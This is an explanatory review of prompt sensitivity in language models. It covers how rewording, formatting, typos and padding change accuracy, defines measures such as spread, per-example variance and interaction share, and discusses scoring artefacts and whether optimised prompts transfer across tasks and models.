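# Do fixes for prompt sensitivity in language models generalise across tasks?

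## What is prompt sensitivity, and what would a general fix have to do?

Prompt sensitivity is the change in a language model's output, or in its score on a test, when someone rewords or reformats a prompt without changing what it asks. A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). It writes an answer by adding one token at a time to the prompt, which is the text it starts from. Researchers usually build prompts from a template, a fixed wording and layout with slots for each example of a task. They can therefore present the same question in many ways by changing the template.

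*Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026), a master's thesis at the University of Potsdam, gives an example from COPA, a test in which the model picks the likelier cause or effect of an event. In the example, a man received a parking ticket. The possible causes are that he parallel parked on the street (option 1) or that the parking meter expired (option 2).

| Template | Answer from a one-billion-parameter Llama model |
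|---|---|
| [event] What's the best option? [option 1] [option 2] We are looking for a cause | He parallel parked (wrong) |
| [event] Select the most plausible cause: [option 1] [option 2] | The meter expired (right) |

Sadrieh tried seven templates on this question, and four of them produced the right answer. The model had already been trained on several wordings per task. The question is one of the six in COPA on which this model's answers varied most, so its answers to an ordinary question vary less.

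### Kinds of change

The format of a template is everything apart from its wording, such as separators, spacing, capitals and the labels on answer options. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) defines a small grammar for it. A field consists of a descriptor such as "Passage", a separator such as a colon, and a slot for the text. A template joins fields with spacing, and a list of options adds a numbering style and a wrapper such as round or square brackets. Equivalent formats share the same descriptors and arrangement of fields, and differ only in features such as separators, spacing and capitals.

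A paraphrase changes a prompt's wording. *perturber* (2026), a software service that generates altered prompts, can replace the vocabulary while keeping the sentence structure, reword the prompt freely, simplify its language, or translate it into another language and back. Translating through a more distant language moves the text further from the original, so "same meaning" is partly a matter of degree.

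Structural changes rearrange a prompt but keep most of its wording. Some are as small as a switch from active to passive voice. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) uses changes of this kind, rearranging the parts of a single sentence without changing the conditions under which it is true. Others affect the whole prompt. In *Does Prompt Formatting Have Any Impact on LLM Performance?*, He, Rungta and colleagues (2024) found that switching between Markdown and JSON, two ways of marking up text, changed GPT-3.5's accuracy on one subject in MMLU, an exam-style test.

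Prompts can also contain typing errors. *Brittlebench* (2026) groups typos with split words, merged words and stray spaces, and found that adding more changes of one type made performance worse. It also covers padding the prompt with extra text and adding things like a persona or an emotional phrase, though these hardly look like rewording.

The order of few-shot examples, a handful of solved cases placed before the question, also matters. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) describes experiments from 2022 in which reordering these examples caused large swings in accuracy, and the best order for one model often did not carry over to another. The paper's own experiments show that formatting matters here too, since changing the separator between the examples can shift accuracy by 30 points.

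These kinds overlap. Sclar and colleagues treat an extra space as a matter of format, *Brittlebench* treats it as a form of word manipulation, and Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, classify it as an orthographic error. A claim that a method protects against "formatting" or "typos" is therefore hard to interpret without a list of the actual edits.

### The 2023 measurements

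Sclar and colleagues tested ten random formats on each of 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, keeping the few-shot examples and their order fixed so that only the format varied. On LLaMA-2-13B, equivalent formats differed by up to 76 accuracy points. But the median gap between the best and worst format, over all models and settings, was 7.5 points, though one task in five had a gap of at least 15 points in every LLaMA-2 setting. In a task on classifying stereotypes, deleting the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%.

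Bigger models, more examples in the prompt and instruction tuning (explained below) all left substantial gaps. When the team searched 320 formats per task on GPT-3.5, the median gap was 6.4 points and the maximum was 56. These models are old, and current ones need to be measured separately.

Two of the less quoted results bear more directly on fixes. A format's success on one model was only weak evidence that it would succeed on another. And when the team made two small edits to a format in a row, accuracy rose both times or fell both times in about a third of cases, which is what one would expect if the original and the two edited versions were put in random order. Making small edits one after another is therefore unlikely to improve a format much.

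### Why a model reacts to wording

Nothing in how a language model works guarantees that equivalent prompts will get the same answer. The network turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The resulting vector at the last position determines the probabilities of the next token. Two wordings of a prompt start out as different vectors, so their outputs will agree only if the layers make those vectors similar or the difference happens not to affect the answer.

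Liu and Chu put this into a formula. Let $h_0$ and $h_1$ be the model's internal vectors for two equivalent prompts, and $\pi(y \mid h)$ the probability of the correct next token $y$. A first-order Taylor expansion, which treats the model as a straight line in the neighbourhood of $h_0$, combines with the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to give, approximately,

$$|\log \pi(y \mid h_1) - \log \pi(y \mid h_0)| \;\le\; \|\nabla_h \log \pi(y \mid h_0)\| \cdot \|h_1 - h_0\|.$$

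The first factor on the right measures how strongly the log probability of the answer responds to a small shift in the vector. The second is the distance between the two prompts inside the model. If their product were close to zero, changing the wording could hardly affect the log probability of the answer.

For comparison, Liu and Chu trained an image classifier. Images of the same class moved closer together through most of its layers, whereas equivalent prompts in language models moved apart. In Llama3.2-3B, on a set of science questions, the distance between equivalent prompts grew from nearly 0 to about 70 across the layers. The upper bound rose with it, even though the first factor shrank.

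A high upper bound allows a difference but does not produce one. Liu and Chu therefore also forced the distance to zero at a chosen layer, and sensitivity fell consistently. This supports their account, though the drop is not very surprising, since two prompts with identical vectors at one layer have little room to differ afterwards. The contrast with the image classifier also needs some care. The classifier's distances are between vectors scaled to length 1, which can be at most 2 apart. A distance of 70 must therefore be between unscaled vectors, and part of the growth may come from vectors getting longer. All the models had 4 billion parameters or fewer. A straight-line approximation is also least accurate when the two points are far apart.

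In the same experiments, typos moved the internal vectors furthest on open-ended instructions, followed by stray spaces and punctuation, then paraphrases. Liu and Chu's explanation is that a typo breaks a word into different tokens, whereas a paraphrase leaves most tokens unchanged. Their paraphrases replaced only one to three words, so a freer rewording might well move the vectors further.

### Spread, per-example variance and interaction share

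Suppose a test has $m$ questions and $k$ templates. Let $s_{j,l}$ be the score on question $j$ under template $l$: 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one, or something in between where the grading allows partial credit. The accuracy of template $l$ is then $a_l = \frac{1}{m}\sum_j s_{j,l}$, and the spread, as Sclar and colleagues define it, is

$$\text{spread} = \max_l a_l - \min_l a_l .$$

Spread is easy to interpret, but adding templates can only increase it or leave it unchanged, so spreads from studies with different numbers of templates are not directly comparable. Sclar and colleagues estimated that going from ten formats to twenty would increase the spread by at least 5 points on about 17% of tasks.

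Spread also averages over the questions before it compares the templates, and that can hide a good deal. Sadrieh reverses the order and first looks at how much the score on a single question varies. With $\bar{s}_j$ as the mean score on question $j$ over all templates, the per-example variance (the thesis has "local variance") is

$$V = \frac{1}{m}\sum_j v_j, \qquad v_j = \frac{1}{k}\sum_l (s_{j,l} - \bar{s}_j)^2 .$$

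A third measure connects the two views. Take the gap between the best and worst score on each question, average it over the questions, and compare the spread with it:

$$\text{gap} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_j \left(\max_l s_{j,l} - \min_l s_{j,l}\right), \qquad \text{interaction share} = 1 - \frac{\text{spread}}{\text{gap}} .$$

The spread can never exceed the average gap, since no single template can do better than the best template for each question. An interaction share of 0 means that one template is best on every question and one is worst on every question. As the share approaches 1, the best template depends more and more on the question. (If the gap is zero the share has no value, and there is no sensitivity to explain.)

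A test with four questions and two templates makes the difference plain.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template A | right | right | wrong | wrong | 50% |
| Template B | wrong | wrong | right | right | 50% |

Every answer depends on the template, but the two accuracies don't show this because both are 50%, making the spread zero. The gap is 1 on each question, so the interaction share is 1 − 0/1 = 1, and the per-example variance is 0.25, the highest value that right-or-wrong scoring allows.

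Suppose instead that template A is right on all four questions and template B on none. The variance is still 0.25, but the spread is 1 and the interaction share is 0. The remedy is simply to use template A. In the original table, neither template is better, so choosing one for the whole test gains nothing. This is why Sadrieh concludes that merely reselecting or reweighting templates cannot remove the problem.

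Real data tend to fall in between. On the six COPA questions above, the best template got five right and the worst got two, a spread of one half. Every question had at least one template that succeeded and one that failed, so the gap is 1 and the interaction share is one half. Sadrieh's average over 11 datasets and four models is close, at 54%.

Variance can also mislead, because a model that gives a wrong answer under every template has a variance of zero on that question. One of the six COPA questions asks what followed when a couple got engaged, and the Llama model gave the right answer, that they planned a wedding, under three of the seven templates. After training with a method designed to reduce sensitivity, the same base model gave the wrong answer, that the couple took some time apart, under all seven, and the variance on that question dropped from about 0.24 to 0.

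Sadrieh therefore also computes the variance on solvable examples only, meaning those that the model gets right under at least one template:

$$V_{\text{solvable}} = \frac{1}{|J|}\sum_{j \in J} v_j, \qquad J = \{\, j : \max_l s_{j,l} \ge \theta \,\},$$

where $\theta$ is the score that counts as right. This takes away the credit for uniform failure. It does not register the failure either, since the engaged couple simply drops out of the average, and two versions of a model may end up with averages over different sets of questions. So a fix has to lower the solvable-only variance and at the same time hold up the average accuracy. Either number can improve while the other gets worse.

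### What "generalise" can mean

Some fixes change the prompt or adjust the answer probabilities without changing the model, while others train the model further. Fine-tuning trains an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of data. Full fine-tuning can change all of the model's weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. Instruction tuning is fine-tuning on tasks phrased as instructions, with their answers. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that uses less computing power because it leaves the original weights fixed and trains small matrices added to them. Sadrieh fully fine-tuned two models of about 0.6 and 1 billion parameters but used LoRA on two models of 8 billion, so any difference between the small and large models in that study could come from size or from the training method.

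Researchers develop every fix on particular data and hope it works elsewhere. "Elsewhere" can mean at least six things, listed here in rough order of difficulty.

1. New examples: the task and the templates stay the same and only the questions are new. Sadrieh's validation data are of this kind.
2. New templates for the same task. A model trained on five phrasings of a sentiment question meets a sixth.
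3. A different mix of answers. A correction worked out on data where "yes" and "no" are equally common may go wrong where nearly every right answer is "no".
4. Unseen tasks, meaning types of task absent from the data on which the fix was developed. Sadrieh trained on 48 datasets, among them question answering, summarisation and sentiment classification, and tested on 11 others that require, for example, judging whether one sentence follows from another.
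5. Other models. For a prompt, this means that the same text works on a different model. For a training method, it means that the same recipe works when someone repeats it from a different starting model.
6. Free-form output. Many tests only check which of a few listed answers the model finds most probable. In ordinary use the model writes its own text, and the text can change while the ranking of the listed answers stays put.

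The order is not strict, since a method can succeed at a hard step and fail at an easier one. Experiments also tend to combine several steps. *Prompt-Robust Language Models* (2026) uses different tasks for training and testing, as Sadrieh does, but each dataset also has its own templates, so poor results on the test tasks may come from the new task, the new phrasing or both.

Keeping training and test tasks separate also takes more than splitting up a list of datasets. Some of the templates available for HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test, turn it into topic classification, which was one of Sadrieh's training tasks. Sadrieh removed these templates by hand, because otherwise a training task would have been counted as unseen. Every later claim that a remedy "generalises" belongs on this scale at the hardest step its tests covered.

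## How sensitive are current models, and how much of it comes from the scoring?

Sclar and colleagues found their median gap of 7.5 points on models from 2023 or earlier. *Brittlebench*, written mostly by researchers at Meta, tested newer ones: GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and six open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families. The open-weight models have 4 to 70 billion parameters. The main results come from six multiple-choice tests, including MMLU and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

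### How much accuracy the newer models lose

The team altered each test in 15 ways. Six damage words or spacing, for instance by deleting small words like "of". Three pad both ends of the prompt with quotation marks, spaces or line breaks. Three add material such as a persona, and the last three are plain paraphrases written by GPT-4o.

Some of the changes are heavy. By default, each word has a 50% chance of receiving a typo, far more than most people make. To check that the answers had not changed, the team had GPT-5 review 2,400 questions with typos, missing small words, or merged or split words. It found only five in which the change had destroyed something essential, such as the phrase "greater than".

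The table shows how many accuracy points each model lost, on average over the six tests, under the most harmful change in each group. The prompts contained no few-shot examples.

| Model | Words and spacing | Padding | Added material | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
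| Qwen3 8B | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

*Brittlebench* describes the commercial models as about as susceptible as the open ones. Its results support this for damaged words and spacing, where Claude Opus 4.5 lost 6.5 points and the three largest open models lost 7.1 to 7.5, a difference well within the margin of error. The gap was larger for padding, which lowered Claude's score by 1.9 points and the open models' scores by 5.4 to 21.6. Averaged over the four groups, Claude's loss of 2.6 points was the smallest of any model. GPT-5 did worse, but *Brittlebench* ran it with minimal reasoning and treats its scores as a lower bound.

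Paraphrases barely lowered the average scores of seven of the eight models, though averages can hide changes on individual questions. This fits Liu and Chu's finding that typos moved smaller models' internal vectors further than paraphrases did. The team suggests another possible reason, that a language model's paraphrase may make a question clearer and easier.

Changes can also compound. When the team applied two in a row to MMLU questions, Qwen3 8B lost up to about 45 points, and the loss depended on which change came first.

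A single change altered the order of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases, though many of these reorderings must have been small. The team measured agreement between rankings with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when the order is identical and, with six models, 0.94 when two neighbours swap places. Extra spaces around punctuation gave an average of 0.91, only slightly more disruption than one such swap. Padding with line breaks gave 0.63, which requires several swaps or one model moving several places.

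Both commercial models date from 2025, and their makers have released stronger ones since. The figures may not hold for those.

### Separating brittleness from difficulty

A model can have an uneven record on a test because some questions are hard for it or because its answers depend on the prompt. *Brittlebench* separates the two. Let $Y$ be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, $D$ the question and $P$ the version of the prompt. The variance of $Y$ over all questions and versions is then

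$$\operatorname{Var}(Y) = \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}_D\big(\mathbb{E}_P[Y \mid D]\big)}_{\text{difficulty}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_D\big[\operatorname{Var}_P(Y \mid D)\big]}_{\text{prompt}} .$$

The difficulty term measures how much the questions differ in their average score. The prompt term is the per-example variance defined in the previous section. A model's brittleness score is the prompt term as a share of the total.

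In the earlier example with four questions and two templates, every question has an average score of one half, so the difficulty term is 0 and the brittleness is 100%. If both templates had produced correct answers to the same two questions, each template's accuracy would still have been 50%, but the brittleness would have been 0.

Like the per-example variance, the score does not separate the effect of a bad template from an interaction between templates and questions. It also rises if the testers choose harsher changes. Because the team ran each prompt only once, any randomness in a model's answers counts as brittleness.

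The prompt accounted for roughly half of the variance in most of the open-weight models and more than a quarter in the two commercial ones. It accounted for over half on MMLU and GPQA, whereas difficulty dominated on the other four tests. The team attributes this to saturation, meaning that once most models can handle a test's content, they differ mainly in how well they cope with the way it is presented. I expect guessing also matters on GPQA, because its questions are hard for small models and a guessed answer changes easily when the prompt does.

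### Which models are less sensitive

Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, compared 50 open models by looking at how their answers arise from the words of a question. An "interaction" here is the joint effect of several words, and has nothing to do with the interaction share of the previous section. Their example is "green hand", an idiom for a beginner. Let $v$ be the log odds that the model gives to the correct next token, computed with some of the words masked. The interaction between the two words is

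$$I = v(\text{green, hand}) - v(\text{green}) - v(\text{hand}) + v(\text{neither}).$$

If $v$ is 3 with both words, 1 with only "green", 0.5 with only "hand" and 0 with neither, the interaction is 1.5, which is what the pair contributes beyond what the two words contribute separately. For a larger set of words $S$, the formula becomes $I_S = \sum_{S' \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|S'|}\, v(S')$.

The team computed the interactions for the same question under two templates. For each strong interaction, they divided the difference between its two values by the average of their absolute sizes, then averaged the results over interactions, questions and pairs of templates. An interaction that stays the same contributes 0, and one that changes sign contributes 2, the maximum. In a question about which animal does not lay eggs, the joint effect of "lay" and "eggs" went from 0.62 to 0.61 when the template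 changed, which contributed about 0.03. The joint effect of "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" changed sign, from 0.52 to −0.06, and contributed 2.

By this measure, instruction-tuned models were less sensitive than base models, which have had no such tuning, and larger models were less sensitive than smaller ones. Dense models, which use all their weights for every token, were generally less sensitive than mixture-of-experts models, which use only some. Few-shot prompts also produced less sensitivity than zero-shot prompts, which contain no solved examples. All four factors reduced sensitivity mainly by stabilising interactions among a few words, which were already the more stable ones. Interactions among many words remained unstable.

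It is less clear whether this carries over to accuracy. Most strong interactions were unstable even when the model's answer stayed the same, and a change that doesn't affect the output isn't prompt sensitivity in the sense used here. The accuracy figures in *Brittlebench* partly support the finding on model size, since the larger models in each family lost somewhat less accuracy when words were damaged. They do not support the finding on few-shot prompts, since padding lowered accuracy more with solved examples in the prompt than without them for four of the six open-weight models. For Qwen3 8B, the loss rose from 16.5 points to 27.3.

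### The argument that scoring creates the sensitivity

An accuracy figure also depends on how the tester marks answers. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that much of the sensitivity in earlier studies came from the marking. They tested seven models on six tests, with 12 templates for each test. Four of the models were open-weight, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the other three were small commercial models such as GPT-4o-mini. They marked the answers in two ways.

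The first way was to use each test's conventional rule. The three multiple-choice tests used probability ranking, which takes the listed answer to which the model assigns the highest probability. NarrativeQA, a set of questions about stories, used word overlap with a reference answer. This can penalise correct answers, since "Fifty years" earns only half a point if the reference is "50 years". For MATH, a set of mathematics problems, a program extracted the final answer and checked whether it was mathematically equivalent to the reference. The sixth test, SimpleQA, had no conventional rule.

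In the second scoring method, another language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, received the question, the reference answer and the model's response, and judged whether the two answers matched in meaning.

The scoring method sometimes made a large difference. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma-2-9B's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates under probability ranking, with a standard deviation of 28 points. Under the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. (The paper also gives a range of 17 points under the judge, but twelve scores with a standard deviation of 0.5 can differ by at most about 2.5 points.) The average correlation between the rankings of the four open-weight models rose from 0.30 under probability ranking to 0.92 under the judge.

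Two further results support the argument. On MATH, where the conventional rule already accepts equivalent answers, the rankings were equally stable under both scoring methods, with a correlation of 0.96. Two older models also behaved like the newer ones, so the low figures can't simply reflect progress in the models. Under the judge, the standard deviation for Llama-2-7B-Chat fell from 14 points to 2, and its average accuracy rose from 37% to 56%.

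Ranking may have failed so badly because several of the templates tell the model to reply with a sentence such as "I have chosen option [choice]". The natural next token is then "I", but ranking compares the probabilities of the four option letters straight after the prompt, when the model was not about to write any of them. Hua and colleagues don't break their results down by template, so this is a conjecture.

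Their human marking, however, weakens their conclusion. Three students marked the answers to 50 questions per test under all 12 templates. On 27% of the questions, the answer was right under some templates and wrong under others. The figure was 14% on ARC-Challenge and 48% on GPQA. If sensitivity came only from scoring, careful human marking should have removed these differences. Some of them do have other causes, since on MATH, for instance, the few-shot examples changed along with the template.

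Hua and colleagues read these results as evidence that templates have minimal impact. The measures from the previous section suggest instead that better scoring removed most of the differences between templates, while many individual answers still depended on the template. For Gemma-2-9B on ARC-Challenge, the average gap per question was 0.14, since 14% of the questions changed between right and wrong. The spread under the judge was at most about 0.025, so the interaction share was at least $1 - 0.025/0.14$, or about 0.8. This estimate is rough because the gap comes from 50 questions and the spread from the whole test.

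The experiment's templates vary wording, layout and option labels, but they don't include typos or padding, which caused most of the performance loss in *Brittlebench*. Both studies found that paraphrasing hardly changed average accuracy.

### Why ranking is stable in one study and unstable in another

In *When Punctuation Matters*, Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2025) also compared scoring rules and got what looks like the opposite result. They tested eight open models with up to 9 billion parameters on 52 classification and multiple-choice tasks, varying only the prompt format. They scored the models both on written answers, which had to match the reference exactly after some tidying, and by probability ranking. Scores for written answers varied more on all eight models, with a standard deviation across formats of 5.5 to 16 points, compared with 1.5 to 4.5 points for ranking.

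Both studies included a Gemma 2 model with 9 billion parameters, which makes the conflict easy to see.

| Study | Scoring rule | Standard deviation across templates |
|---|---|---|
| Hua and colleagues, ARC-Challenge | Probability ranking | 28 points |
| Hua and colleagues, ARC-Challenge | Judge | 0.5 points |
| Seleznyov and colleagues, 52 tasks | Probability ranking | 1.5 points |
| Seleznyov and colleagues, 52 tasks | Written answer, exact match | 16 points |

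The prompts probably explain most of this difference. Seleznyov and colleagues by default put two solved examples before each question, in the same format as the question. The examples show the model that a bare answer comes next, so ranking checks for the answer in the right place. The multiple-choice templates of Hua and colleagues have no examples, and some call for a full sentence. In both studies, the unstable scoring rule may be the one that checked for the answer where the model did not always put it.

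Exact matching can go wrong in the same way, because it rejects a right answer that has an extra word. The Gemma model's median accuracy across formats was 55% with written answers and 66% with ranking, which is consistent with exact matching rejecting right answers. Llama 3.1 8B's median was 63% under both rules, but its standard deviation was almost twice as high with written answers. A few formats with many failed matches could raise the standard deviation this way while barely changing the median.

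Sadrieh argues against ranking because it only requires the right option to stay slightly ahead of the others, whatever happens to the text that the model would write. A calculation with invented numbers shows how the ranking and the text can differ. Suppose the model's answer to the parking-ticket question starts with "He" with probability 0.50 and with "The" with probability 0.40. After "He" it continues "parallel parked" with probability 0.6, and after "The" it continues "meter expired" with probability 0.9.

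| | First word: "He" / "The" | Whole answer: parked / meter | Written answer | Ranked answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 0.50 / 0.40 | 0.30 / 0.36 | He parallel parked | The meter expired |
| Reworded prompt | 0.44 / 0.46 | 0.26 / 0.41 | The meter expired | The meter expired |

When a model always writes the most likely next token, the first word determines its answer, so a small shift in the probabilities for that word reverses the written answer. The ranking is based on the probability of each whole answer and stays the same. Someone who measured only the ranking would conclude that the rewording had no effect.

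In Sadrieh's experiments, the difference between the best and worst template shrank under ranking for all four models, and on Qwen3-8B most of the training methods compared became statistically indistinguishable. The shrinkage alone could mean either that ranking hid real sensitivity or that it removed marking errors. But Sadrieh also read samples of the output and found the answers in the expected form. On the COPA questions, the models always wrote one of the two options, so a judge would also have recorded the changes between templates. These models had already been trained on many tasks with short reference answers, so answers in the wrong form are probably rarer in them than in the models that Hua and colleagues tested.

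### How a change of scoring can pass for a fix

Replacing exact matching with ranking cut the Gemma model's standard deviation from 16 points to 1.5 and raised its typical accuracy by 11 points, with no change to the model's weights. If a researcher scored the original model by exact matching and the repaired model by ranking, even an ineffective fix would appear to work well.

Even when the scoring rule stays the same, a fix can reduce the measured spread between templates without changing which options the model chooses. Suppose a model chooses the right option on the same 60 of 100 questions under two templates. Under template A it replies with a bare letter, but under template B it puts half of its right answers into a sentence, which exact matching rejects. The accuracies are 60% and 30%, a spread of 30 points. If adding a few solved examples that end in a bare letter makes the model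 drop the sentences, the spread falls to zero, although the template never affected the model's choice of option. The same fix may do nothing on a task where the template does affect that choice.

Some of the sensitivity that *Brittlebench* reports may come from its scoring. Its main results count only the option that a model places inside an answer tag, so a correct answer elsewhere in the text gets no credit. A side experiment on step-by-step reasoning instead left out questions from which no answer could be extracted. In that experiment, Claude Opus 4.5 without step-by-step reasoning lost an average of 2.8 points to typos, missing small words and extra spaces, compared with 5.1 points in the main results. Its accuracy on the unaltered questions was 92% in the side experiment and 79% in the main one. The two experiments may weight the tests differently, so the scoring rule may not explain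 the whole difference.

Some failures of form are real failures, though, not artefacts of the scoring. On HumanEval, a programming test in which the model completes a Python function, damaged words in the prompt cut the score of Llama 3.3 70B from 47.6% to 1.8%. The models had copied the damage into their code, writing, for example, "return numbe r", so the code no longer ran even where its logic was sound. A lenient judge might accept such an answer, but nobody could use it. An answer that another program has to read from a tag is likewise unusable if the tag is missing or malformed.

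A test of a fix therefore needs to use the same scoring rule before and after, and the rule has to suit how people will use the output. It also helps to score the answers again for meaning alone and compute the per-example variance from those scores. If the fix lowers the variance under the strict rule but not when answers are scored for meaning, it has taught the model where to put its answer, but the answer itself still depends on the prompt's wording.

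## Can a good prompt be found once and reused on other tasks?

If a model does badly with one wording of a prompt, the easiest fix is to find a better wording. This doesn't require access to the model's weights. A program can do it through prompt search, also called automatic prompt optimisation, by proposing wordings, scoring them on sample data and keeping the best.

### How prompt search works

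Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, compared six search methods on eight models, with chess puzzles as the task. One of the methods, COPRO, works like this:

1. The search starts from a plain instruction, "Solve the chess puzzle by finding the single best move."
2. A second language model, in this case Gemini 3.5 Flash, writes several alternative instructions.
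3. The model that is to use the prompt tries training puzzles under each alternative, and each alternative gets a score, the share of puzzles solved.
4. The program keeps the instructions with the best scores, the second model writes new variants of them, and the scoring starts again.
5. After the last round, the winning instruction faces 559 puzzles that played no part in the search.

Let $x$ be a chess position, $y$ the right move, and $f(x; \theta, p)$ the move that a model with weights $\theta$ chooses under prompt $p$. Let $\ell$ be the error, 0 for a right move and 1 for a wrong one. The search looks for

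$$p^* = \arg\min_p \sum_{(x,y)} \ell\big(f(x; \theta, p),\, y\big).$$

The weights stay fixed, and the sum covers examples of one task answered by one model, so $p^*$ is the best prompt only for that task and model. The formula also doesn't account for how the score changes when someone rewords $p^*$, so a search can select a prompt that scores well even if slightly different prompts score badly.

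Sadrieh describes two methods that deal with sensitivity more directly, though both still tune a prompt on particular data. COPLE replaces individual words in the prompt, guided by how strongly each word affects the results on a batch of sample tasks. BATprompt deliberately alters the input and has the language model revise the prompt until the prompt works despite the changes.

When the task changes, the user needs new examples with known answers and a way to score them, and then has to run the search again and test the resulting prompt on fresh examples. The computing can be cheap (the whole chess study cost about $800), but the examples may cost more. Lesort and colleagues chose chess partly because puzzles come with solutions, whereas for most tasks someone has to write or check the answers. Five of the six methods can also put solved examples into the prompt, and solved chess positions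 don't help a model summarise news.

Search doesn't always help even on the task it was run on. Across the methods and models Lesort and colleagues tested, some scores rose, some fell and some didn't change. Some of the gains may come from better formatting. The models had to return their moves in a fixed format, and a reply the program couldn't read counted as wrong. Under the starting instruction, 9% of Muse Spark 1.2's moves were illegal, although the prompt listed every legal move. Lesort and colleagues note that bad formatting can cause illegal moves and that better formatting instructions alone could raise some models' scores.

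### Moving an optimised prompt to a new task or model

*Reward-Free Evolving Agents via Pairwise Validator* (2026) directly tested reuse across tasks by developing prompts for Qwen3-8B on four tasks and trying each prompt on the other three. The tasks were combining facts from several documents, obeying constraints that a program can check, judging whether evidence supports a claim, and removing personal information from text. The prompts were specialised to the task they came from. This is hardly surprising with such different tasks, since advice on removing names from a text can't help much with combining facts. The result is weaker evidence about closely related tasks, such as two sets of reading questions.

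*Transfer-Prompting* (2025) reports that PaLM 2-L-IT, an older Google model, scored 43% with a general prompt for multiple-choice questions and 56% with a version that included medical context. Adapting the prompt added 13 points, but this does not show that the general prompt did any harm.

More of the evidence is about moving a prompt to another model while the task stays the same. *Distilling Reasoning Traces into Advisory Prompts for Software Engineering Tasks* (2026) tests four models and compares each model's gain from its own optimised prompt with its gain from prompts made for the other three.

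| Task | Gain with own prompt (points) | Gain with another model's prompt (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting exceptions in code | 6.0 | 4.4 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming problems) | 3.6 | 2.7 |
| Predicting a program's input | 3.5 | −0.7 |
| Predicting a program's output | 0.8 | −0.7 |
| All evaluations | 3.5 | 1.3 |

About three quarters of the gain carried over to the first two tasks and none of it to the others. On the two prediction tasks with negative averages, the median effect was still slightly positive, so a minority of large losses must have outweighed the gains. A reused prompt may therefore do no harm in most cases and cause a large loss in a few.

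Other tests gave similar results. In *No Loss, No Gain* (2025), prompts optimised on DeepSeek-V3 for five reasoning tasks usually still beat the starting prompts on Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4.1, but generally by less than on DeepSeek-V3. In a few cases they did worse than the starting prompts. *Reward-Free Evolving Agents via Pairwise Validator* also found that most of its task-specialised prompts still helped on models from other families.

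The most favourable result comes from *Are Prompt Optimizers Blind?* (2026), which covers questions about images such as medical scans and charts. Prompts that a new search method had developed on three other models were used unchanged on Qwen3.5-4B. They scored 1.2 to 2.8 points higher than a prompt that a rival method, TextGrad, had developed on Qwen3.5-4B itself. But this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of moving prompts between models, because it also reflects the quality of the two methods. The prompt that the new method developed on Qwen3.5-4B averaged 75.0%, while its transferred prompts averaged 71.5% to 73.1%, a drop of 1.9 to 3.5 points.

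How much a prompt spells out may affect whether it still works on another model. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) used a program to shorten the solved examples in a prompt for each of six models, then tested each shortened prompt on the other five. The prompt shortened for Gemma-2-9B averaged 96.7% on the other models, measured by how well their outputs kept to the task's constraints. The one shortened for Qwen-2.5-32B failed on all five. The paper attributes this to very short examples leaving out things that one model can fill in for itself and others can't.

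### Do fuller instructions reduce sensitivity?

Even if a particular prompt does not carry over to other tasks, a rule for writing prompts might, such as stating the task in full. In *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification*, Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues (2026) argue that many studies found high sensitivity because their prompts left out so much information about the task. They compared minimal prompts, which contain no instruction, with instruction prompts, which name the task and list the permitted labels. They used ten prompts of each kind for each of three tasks: SST2 (classifying comments on films as positive or negative), AG News (sorting news into four topics) and MMLU (answering exam questions). They tested three Llama models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version.

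The table gives some of the results for base models, with the most probable label counted as the model's answer. Each cell contains the mean accuracy over ten prompts, with the standard deviation in brackets.

| Model and task | Minimal prompts | Instruction prompts |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, MMLU | 43.6% (14.4) | 57.0% (0.6) |
| LLaMA-2-13B, MMLU | 37.6% (12.3) | 41.6% (2.2) |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, SST2 | 69.2% (7.3) | 85.4% (4.3) |
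| LLaMA-3.2-3B, SST2 | 82.6% (5.1) | 77.6% (11.9) |
| LLaMA-2-13B, AG News | 60.5% (7.6) | 49.4% (3.8) |

Whether fuller instructions help depends on both the task and the model. On MMLU, they removed most of the variation between prompts and raised accuracy. On SST2, they helped one model and hurt another. On AG News, they lowered the accuracy of all three base models. LLaMA-2's standard deviation halved on that task, but its accuracy fell by 11 points, while the accuracy of its instruction-tuned version rose from 61.6% to 70.4%.

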